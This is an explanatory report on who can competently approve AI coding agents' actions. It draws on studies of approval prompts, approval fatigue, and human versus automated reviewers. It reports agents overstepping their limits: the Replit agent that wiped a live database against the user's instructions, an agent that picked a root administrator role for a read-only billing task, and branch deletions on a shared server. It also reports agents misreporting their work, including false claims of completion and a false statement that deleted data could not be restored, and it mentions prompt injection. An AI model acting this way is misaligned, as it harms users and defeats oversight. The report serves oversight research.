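# Who is qualified to approve an AI agent's actions: competence, delegation and escalation

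## What it means to approve an AI agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's software. While a chatbot can answer a question about a database, an agent can log in to the database and change it. Software developers began using agents early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the later sample was smaller.

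Many AI agents ask a person for permission before certain steps, because a mistake can delete files or expose a password. An action request is an agent's request for permission to take one specific action, and the approver is the person who allows or refuses it. Approval is useful only if the approver can work out what will happen if they say yes, and they often have to do this from a single line of text.

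### Where the software pauses

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers give it a list of tools and wrap it in an ordinary program. When the model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and the values to use, such as the exact command to run. The program runs the command and passes the result back to the model, which writes its next call. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

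The surrounding program pauses for approval after the model has written the call and before anything has run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in the documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, that the program enforces the permission rules and that instructions to the model only influence what the model attempts. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* illustrates the difference with an accident from July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes, but no program enforced that instruction. The agent had working credentials for the live database, and no person saw the command before it ran.

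Developers make different choices about which calls trigger a pause. In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but it runs a built-in list of read-only commands without asking, including `cat`, which prints a file's contents. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents edit freely inside the user's own project folders but ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, since a write there could alter the agent's own permission settings. OpenAI's agent Codex has two layers of control. A sandbox, or walled-off environment, limits what commands can technically reach, and an approval policy sets when Codex must ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox.

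Some agents never ask a person for approval. A program that runs unattended overnight has no approval prompt unless its developers built one, according to the UT Austin lecture. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been moving Claude Code to a default in which a second AI model checks most actions instead of a person.

### What the prompt shows and leaves out

Anthropic's documentation reproduces a typical approval prompt. It shows the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a common command-line program), the description "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The approver can choose yes, yes without being asked again about commands of this kind, yes with a switch to automated review, or no. Other products show about as much. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes an agent service that pauses and returns a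 function's name and input values, which the customer's application presents as a yes-or-no question.

The description of a command deserves some suspicion because the agent wrote it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removes these descriptions and the agent's other prose from its automated reviewer's input, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A human approver sees the description first, in plain English, above a command that may be much harder to read.

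The larger gap is between a command and its effect. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test", and the approval prompt does not show that list. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`, which is the normal way to do it. What "clean" deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. It deletes the build folder in one workspace, but the source code and the project's entire recorded history in another. The two prompts would be identical, so the approver would have to open the Makefile to tell which deletion they were approving.

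According to AWS, reviewers need to see the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, but often do not. AWS describes showing only the proposed action as a common mistake, because it makes review a formality.

### The billing-access request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that its automated reviewer stopped inside the company. In one, somebody had asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a cloud role (a named bundle of permissions) that grants full administrative control at the root of the account. The reviewer blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the person had requested.

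No human approver took part, and Anthropic's short account, published in an announcement promoting the product, does not include the command. Any version of what a person would have seen is therefore a reconstruction. If the prompt followed Claude Code's usual layout, it would have shown a description such as "Grant billing access", a command containing the names of a role and an account, and the usual choices. Everything in the prompt could have been true, since full administrative control includes access to billing.

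To refuse, the approver would have to remember that the task was read-only, know what the named role permits, and know that a role granted at the root applies to everything in the account. Knowing that a narrower role exists would also help, because the approver could name it in a comment on the refusal. Claude Code passes that comment to the agent as the reason, and the agent can then try the right role. An engineer who manages cloud accounts might spot the problem in seconds, while a finance manager who wanted to look at the bills might not know what the role's name meant, despite knowing the task's purpose better than anyone.

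### Plans, finished code and logs

Organisations also have people check an agent's work at other points, but those checks might not have caught the billing request.

The earliest point at which a user can approve an agent's work is the plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes up what it intends to do without editing the project's source. The user then has three main options, according to Anthropic's documentation: accept the plan and let the work run under automated review, accept it but approve each edit individually, or keep planning. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more closely, but it may equally be that plans are more often wrong or that users have stronger opinions about them.

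A plan for the billing task would have read something like "give this user read-only access to billing", and a careful approver would have been right to accept it. The mistake came later, in the choice of role. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The rule in the UT Austin lecture is that approval should cover one exact effect, never a goal. In its design, the program computes a digital fingerprint of the exact request, including targets, values and timing, and the approval lapses if any of these change or after fifteen minutes.

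Code review happens after the code is written. A colleague reads the diff, a list of the lines that changed, usually before the new code joins the main version. Reviewers can take their time and come back to a diff, which they can't do with an action that has already run. But a diff contains only what ended up in the project's files. If an agent assigns a cloud role, it changes a setting in a cloud account, and the diff might well be empty.

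Reading a secret leaves even less of a trace. Wu, Chen and colleagues recorded an agent running `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script whose name suggests that it checks a project's dependencies, the outside packages the project relies on. The script opened a file called `.env`, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, printed a short output, and tried to connect to three network addresses, but the sandbox blocked the connections. It changed no files. With the network open, a script like this could have sent the keys to a stranger before anyone reviewed the code, and a reviewer would then have correctly found nothing wrong with the code.

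A rule against reading `.env` might not have helped either. In Claude Code, such rules cover the agent's own file tools and recognised commands like `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for that case. Action approval happens before the script runs, so an approver who reads the script can prevent it from opening the file.

Being good at code review also doesn't seem to make someone good at approving actions. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not significantly less likely than the others to approve actions without a close look. However, those who inspected diffs did report taking more care with some of the riskier kinds of action. These findings are self-reported, so they describe habits as the developers remember them.

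The last check is an audit, in which someone reads the record of what the agent did. Codex can export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls and blocked network connections. OpenAI uses these logs internally to reconstruct what the user and the agent were trying to do when a security alert goes off. An audit of the billing task would show an administrator role that somebody needs to remove, but only after the role had gone live. Somebody can replace a stolen key, but it may already have been used.

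Only 41 of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues logged or audited agent actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 57.9% of the software practitioners they surveyed wanted lasting records or audit logs. These records have to come from a source other than the agent's own account, which can be wrong. After Replit's agent deleted a user's data, it told the user that restoring the data was impossible, but the restore worked.

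### Two ways to be wrong

A dangerous request is one that would cause serious harm if the approver allowed it, whatever the agent intended. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might make one. It can overeagerly go past what the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow hostile instructions planted in a web page or file (a prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. The billing request looks like one of the first two. The approver does not need to determine the cause, because the right response in all four cases is to block the action.

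An approver can err by allowing a dangerous request or by refusing a harmless one. The catch rate measures how well an approver avoids the first error. It is the share of dangerous requests that the approver blocks or passes to someone better placed to decide. It leaves out harmless requests because counting them can make an approver who misses dangerous ones look accurate. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, an approver who allows everything is right 99.5% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. An approver who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but also stops 995 legitimate requests.

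Any real reviewer falls between those two, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic's published figures for its automated reviewer show this tradeoff. A fast first stage, tuned to be suspicious, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage to reconsider the flagged actions cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the sample of real dangerous actions had only 52 cases, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

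A single wrongful refusal usually does little harm, because the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. But this also limits what a refusal achieves. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was respecting the limits they had tried to set. Refusing a command does not rule out the approach behind it unless the approver rejects that approach too.

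### Four questions for the approver

Approving an action includes judging whether it serves the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that did not fit what they had asked for. Fit depends on extent as well as topic. One interviewee had given an agent access to an entire workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too, without exceeding its permissions. The billing request is also on topic but would grant far more power than the task needs.

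The approver has to look beyond the command itself to what it could affect. The UT Austin lecture sorts actions by their impact, regardless of how hard they are to carry out. This is sensible because one short line can grant control of an entire account.

An approver has to ask whether both the agent's action and its consequences can be undone. For example, an administrator can withdraw a role about as quickly as the agent assigned it, but anything somebody did with the role in the meantime, such as copying customer records or deleting backups, may be permanent.

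Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they considered risk, scope, familiarity and time pressure, but did not mention asking whether they were the right person to decide. That is understandable, since a coding agent shows its prompt to whoever is at the keyboard. AWS considers that arrangement suitable when the application's user is also the approver, and describes separate workflows for sending a request to a reviewer with a different role. An engineer may recognise the administrator role at once and still have no authority over who administers the company's account.

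## What an approver needs to know

An approver is competent if they have the knowledge and skill to judge a given class of action requests correctly. The class matters because someone who judges file edits well may not know what a cloud role permits.

To be competent, an approver needs to know the task and its purpose, the system the agent wants to act on, the ways agents tend to fail, the organisation's rules, and the limits of their own knowledge. Judging the billing-access request, in which an agent was asked to set up read-only access but chose a role with full administrative control, requires all five.

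### The task and its purpose

An approver needs to know what was requested in order to judge a command. If someone asked for read-only access to billing and the agent's command assigns an administrator role, an approver who hasn't seen the request may not notice the mismatch, because companies have many legitimate reasons to assign that role.

Developers seem to rely heavily on knowledge of the task. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but developers can also notice that an agent is heading in the wrong direction without knowing much about the command.

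### The system the agent acts on

The approver also has to know what the command does, what it affects and whether anyone can undo it. In the billing case, the cloud provider's documentation describes the role but not what the company keeps in the account, so an excellent engineer hired last week could underestimate the damage.

A study of code review suggests that this local knowledge helps reviewers catch flaws. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews that caught a security flaw in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a flaw in it, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (1 would mean no difference). Reviewers who had done more reviews across the whole project were slightly less likely to catch one. The paper suggests that frequent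 reviewers may have been tired or rushed, or that finding security flaws takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't build.

The type of flaw also mattered. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a person can spot from a line or two of code, but missed 58 of 66 flaws in access control, the rules on who may do what. The researchers collected the caught and missed flaws separately, so these numbers show which flaws are harder to see, not how often reviewers miss them in general. The administrator role is one of the harder flaws to see, because the line that assigns it looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know what the role allows.

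### How agents fail

An approver who knows the few recognisable ways agents tend to go wrong can check for each. Agents can overstep the task, obey planted instructions, or give convincing but wrong accounts of their work. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got plausible but incorrect output.

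An approver can catch an agent that oversteps by comparing the permission it requests with what the task needs. That comparison would have been enough to stop the billing request. To catch hidden instructions, the approver can check what the agent has just read. If the agent opens a web page and then asks to send a file somewhere unrelated to the task, the approver should suspect that the page contained such instructions.

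A wrong account is harder to deal with, because the same model wrote both the command and its description. If the model overlooked the words "read-only" when it chose the role, it will probably overlook them again when it describes the role's purpose. Planted text that influenced the command may also have influenced the description. An approver therefore learns little from the fact that the two match, though a mismatch is a good reason to stop. Independent evidence has to come from something the agent didn't write, such as the provider's page on the role or the project's Makefile, or from a colleague who manages the account.

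Even an accurate explanation may help less than people expect. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition, such as whether every item in a result appears in both of two lists, and raises an error if the condition fails. Participants saw a short function and an AI-written assertion about it, and judged whether the assertion was correct. Some also saw a plain-English comment that described the assertion accurately, left something out, added something, or got it wrong.

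Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. On one function, 92% recognised the correct assertion and 10% recognised the incorrect one. Comments, even accurate ones, gave no overall benefit. Participants did worse with comments that left something out than with accurate comments, and these incomplete comments raised their confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25.

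A description such as "Grant billing access" would resemble those incomplete comments, because it would be true but omit everything else the role grants. The experiment concerned small functions and assertions that older models had written, so it can't show how often such a description would mislead an approver. But it gives approvers a reason to read the command before the description.

### The organisation's rules

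An approver can't work out a company's rules from a command. The company in the billing case might forbid administrator roles outside its infrastructure team, or require every such role to expire after a day. An expert from outside the company could understand the command perfectly and still approve something the company prohibits. A newcomer could also refuse an alarming-looking deletion that company policy requires every month.

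Where a team has no shared rules, an agent's independence depends a lot on which developer is working with it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. The researchers recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval, and who checks the effects.

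### The limits of one's own knowledge

A finance manager who doesn't recognise the role's name can still handle the billing request well by noticing the gap and withholding approval. But in a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Those developers knew that they hadn't understood. It's worse when an approver doesn't realize this, and confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood. Participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong.

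One practical alternative is for approvers to explain in their own words what will change, where, and how they would reverse it. Someone who can only repeat the agent's description hasn't understood the request. This method is untested, although an experiment in Singapore gives some reason to trust questions about what a person has checked more than questions about how sure they feel.

### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

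*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes while working with it. The team, from the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, gave 36 participants six short Python tasks. In each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write one function. Before handing over the code, they could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

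The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In each round of three tasks, it wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. Every solution went through a set of automatic checks. The one with the silent defect passed, but the one with the visible failure did not, and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions, then did three more tasks.

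Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The rate rose with self-rated skill in Python, from 16.7% for the 6 beginners to 39.1% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% for the 7 advanced ones. The correlation was moderate (0.34) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). People who often gave AI agents long tasks were no more thorough or effective than people who rarely did.

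The groups are so small that a single answer can noticeably change a group's result. Six beginners faced two silent defects each and fixed about 2 of the 12. One more fix would have raised their rate from 17% to 25%. The task also made more difference than skill level.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
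| List who attended each class | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order people on a waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Treated capitals as different again while sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
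| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence was barely related to whether they fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Participants who fixed one defect and missed the other usually felt they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

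Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. But in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In the refund task, rerunning the example would not necessarily have exposed the defect, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it at once, because the total should be zero.

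Participants tested a risk that followed from the task's requirements in 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of the 35, they had the evidence on screen but didn't realise what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. The remaining two fixes came about in other ways. An approver would only need to recognise the problem and refuse, so the 39% slightly understates how often these participants noticed the defect.

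Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing the code also takes time, so the difference can't all be attributed to more careful checking.

The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. About 92% of participants did extra checks in both rounds, but they recognised far more of the defects in the second. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Seeing their results may have taught them to look for hidden problems, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Approvers can't learn this way if they never find out about their mistakes.

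A visible failure may also have made participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat the pattern as suggestive.

### Expertise in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people but measures something less closely related to approval. It analyses about 400,000 sessions of the company's coding agent from roughly 235,000 users, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct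 the agent or the other way round.

The ratings measured a person's expertise in the specific task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner on that task. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce would count as an expert on that script.

Sessions rated novice reached what Anthropic calls "verified success" 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or above. A session counted only if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the task or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

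Experts also recovered from problems more often. Among sessions that ran into errors or other trouble, 15% of expert sessions reached verified success, compared with 4% of novice sessions. Novices abandoned 19% of such sessions without writing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Occupation made less difference, with users in software jobs reaching verified success in about 30% of sessions and users in other jobs in 26%.

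However, success here measures whether the user got the work done, not whether anyone blocked a dangerous action. If an agent gave a finance manager administrator rights and the manager confirmed that the bills were now visible, that session could count as a verified success.

The expertise ratings are also a problem, because a model inferred both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. A smooth session gives the agent less reason to correct the user, which may make the user look more expert. Anthropic, which sells the product it studied, acknowledges that the ratings are hard to validate, partly because sessions can be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

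The study helps explain why approval is difficult. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, including which commands to run. A user who responds to an approval prompt therefore has to make the type of decision that users mostly leave to the agent. Each instruction from an expert also set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, so an expert may have more to check per instruction.

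### Does more expertise lead to better approvals?

Approvers with more expertise should catch a larger share of dangerous requests if three things are true: the requests contain signs that a knowledgeable person can recognise, people with more expertise have the relevant knowledge, and they use it when a request appears.

Whether an approver can recognise the signs of a dangerous request depends on what they can see. In the billing case, the role's name would probably have appeared in the command. With `make clean`, the sign is in the Makefile, and the expertise lies in knowing that someone has to open it. An expert who can't open the file, or doesn't have time to, can't judge the request much better than a beginner.

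The claim that experts have the relevant knowledge is doubtful when "expertise" means years of work or a general qualification. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. By contrast, self-rated skill in Python did predict success in the Singapore experiment, though the two experiments set different tasks and the second had only 36 participants.

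Research on security knowledge is similarly mixed. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that managed employees' holidays. They did not mention security. One version of the code allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative amount. Both flaws come from failing to check input, and both were visible in the code.

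Of the 80 participants who received the SQL injection, 52 found it, but only 14 of the 66 who received the unchecked number found that flaw. Many of the successful reviewers said they knew SQL injection or had seen it before. Knowing one attack evidently didn't prepare people for a less familiar flaw with the same cause.

Simple comparisons linked security courses, familiarity with vulnerabilities and keeping up with security news to finding the SQL injection. But when the researchers considered many factors together, reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code had significant effects, while courses and years of experience did not. The finding about frequent reviewing seems to conflict with the Chromium OS study, where people who had done more reviews did slightly worse. But Braz and colleagues asked how often people had reviewed code in the past year, while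 the Chromium OS study counted their reviews to date on one project, so practice could help even if a heavy load hurts.

The remaining premise, that experts use what they know, looks the weakest. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, so they had the knowledge but hadn't been looking. After the same reminder, only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found it.

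Braz and Aeberhard (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of attention more directly, with 150 participants. They report that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. A security checklist added no significant benefit, even when the researchers tailored it to the code and its flaws.

Knowing that agents can be dangerous does not reliably make people review agents' actions closely. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after controlling for how long and how often people had used agents. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. Repetition makes close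 review even less likely. In an experiment that Anthropic ran to compare human approval with its own automated reviewer, 1,053 paid professional testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

This evidence supports a narrow version of the argument, that people do better when they know the particular system or flaw in front of them and are looking for harm. It gives an organisation little reason to assume that its most senior engineer is its best approver.

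Even the narrow version of the claim rests mostly on experiments with finished code. Approving an action could be harder than reviewing finished code, because the approver often has only one line to go on and the agent is waiting, or easier, because the approver doesn't have to fix anything and can refuse on a suspicion. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### What carries over to other actions

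Knowledge of the system is the most specific part of competence. Being able to judge cloud roles is weak evidence that someone can judge a database deletion or the installation of an outside package. The Chromium OS reviewers' advantage with familiar files suggests that the ability may not fully carry over even between two cloud accounts. An organisation should therefore ask whether a person is competent to approve a given class of action on a given system, rather than whether they are "technical".

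The purpose of a task is even more specific because it changes with every task, so no course can teach it in advance. An approver who didn't set the task has to find out what the person who set it wanted.

Rules vary in how widely they apply. A rule that nobody may copy customer data to an outside service applies to every agent and tool, while a rule on who may hold an administrator role matters only for requests that assign one.

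Knowledge of how agents fail carries over best from one kind of task to another. An agent that exceeds its task does much the same thing whether it asks for too large a role or edits files in the wrong project. But this knowledge only tells the approver what to look for. An approver who expects agents to overreach still has to know what a role grants to recognize that an agent has asked for too much. Judging by the Singapore participants, using agents a lot doesn't seem to reliably teach people how they fail. Training in specific failures might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

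The habit of stopping at the limits of one's knowledge should also be general, and it is useful for every class of request. It is less clear whether people who do this well in one field also do it well in another. The less experienced participants in Singapore were not correspondingly less confident, which suggests that people need some knowledge of a field to notice how much they are missing.

Refusing safely takes much less knowledge than approving safely. In the billing case, the finance manager could have refused simply because they didn't understand the role's name, and that would have been the right decision, though it would have caused a delay. To approve a narrower role, they would have needed the provider's documentation or an engineer who knew the account.

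## Why knowledgeable approvers still miss dangerous requests

Approvers can miss dangerous requests they are competent to recognise if they don't read them carefully. The finance manager in the billing case could refuse safely by noticing a role they didn't recognise. An engineer who knows that role well can still approve it by accident if they click yes without reading the line that names it, which is easy to do when the last forty requests were harmless.

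An approver's catch rate is roughly the share of dangerous requests they examine closely, multiplied by the share of those they recognise as dangerous. An expert who closely examines one request in five and recognises 90% of the dangerous ones among those catches 18% of all dangerous requests. A less knowledgeable colleague who examines four in five but recognises only half of the dangerous ones catches 40%.

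This assumes that people examine dangerous requests no more often than harmless ones, which is probably too pessimistic. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. But approvers can only take more care over a request that stands out at first glance, and `make clean` looks routine even when it would delete the source code.

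### Fatigue, habituation and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's scrutiny as they handle many similar requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because people were describing their own habits. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

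Even a well-rested person can develop "fatigue" and stop reading, because people pay less attention to a warning after they have seen it many times. Researchers have documented this effect, called habituation, with computer security warnings.

People also struggle to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Psychologists have studied this problem since Norman Mackworth's work in the 1940s. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people who monitor automated systems get significantly worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch. An approver who sees hundreds of routine commands and an occasional dangerous one has a similar task.

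Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal too readily. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* suggests that people may do this because they prefer to avoid the mental effort of checking an answer. It links this bias to complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little and miss errors. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices, and it is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it cites, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

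An agent that rarely makes mistakes may be harder to supervise than one that often does. Before their experiment in Singapore, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew they weren't checking and blamed a lack of discipline. A third said that when they were busy, they might not even realise they weren't checking.

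In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when they need to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They note that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own, and an approval prompt always presents the agent's choice first. They also cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI, especially just outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Some of their evidence comes from quite different activities, such as essay writing.

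Some inattention may be reasonable, since users have less reason to read an approval prompt if earlier ones rarely told them what would happen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it describes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed too little for anyone to judge the action (some reports involved both).

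### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it never ran anything dangerous.

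The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had allowed, while the testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Program blocked | Program allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
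| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People were a poor backup for the program. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. People would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the program's, so the commands that got past the program seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the program's stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain this drop better than a lack of knowledge, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like partway through a session. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic's article doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

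Fatigue from the session can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers who saw the command early also allowed it. Some may have already had a habit of clicking yes from their earlier work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

So the 13.6% figure may not reflect how people behave at work. An engineer who could lose a real customer database has more reason to read the prompt. But engineers at work might also miss more, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than a plausible mistake such as the billing role. Similar doubts apply to much of the research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

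The experiment also can't show how much competence helps, because Anthropic published no breakdown by expertise. Anthropic describes the participants as "professional testers" in its text, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. An expert who approved a dangerous request without reading it and a beginner who read it carefully without understanding it would both count as misses, although they would need different kinds of help.

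Anthropic evaluated its own product and published the results in an announcement that the product would become the default. The article gives no figure for how often the testers or the program refused harmless commands, so it covers only one of the two kinds of error. Anthropic also says it aimed to compare the program with an average user who clicks through prompts, a lower standard than a careful specialist. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

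### When people caught more

People caught a much larger share of unwanted actions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people decided whether to allow each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The group blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

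Technical expertise can't explain this result. The prompts may have helped, because each described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. Most people can judge whether to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, but far fewer can judge whether to grant a cloud role. The sessions were also short. More than a third of the requests were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

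The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, because some of Yan's overreach was fairly harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68% of the overreach. They may have been judging whether an action seemed useful rather than whether the user had asked for it.

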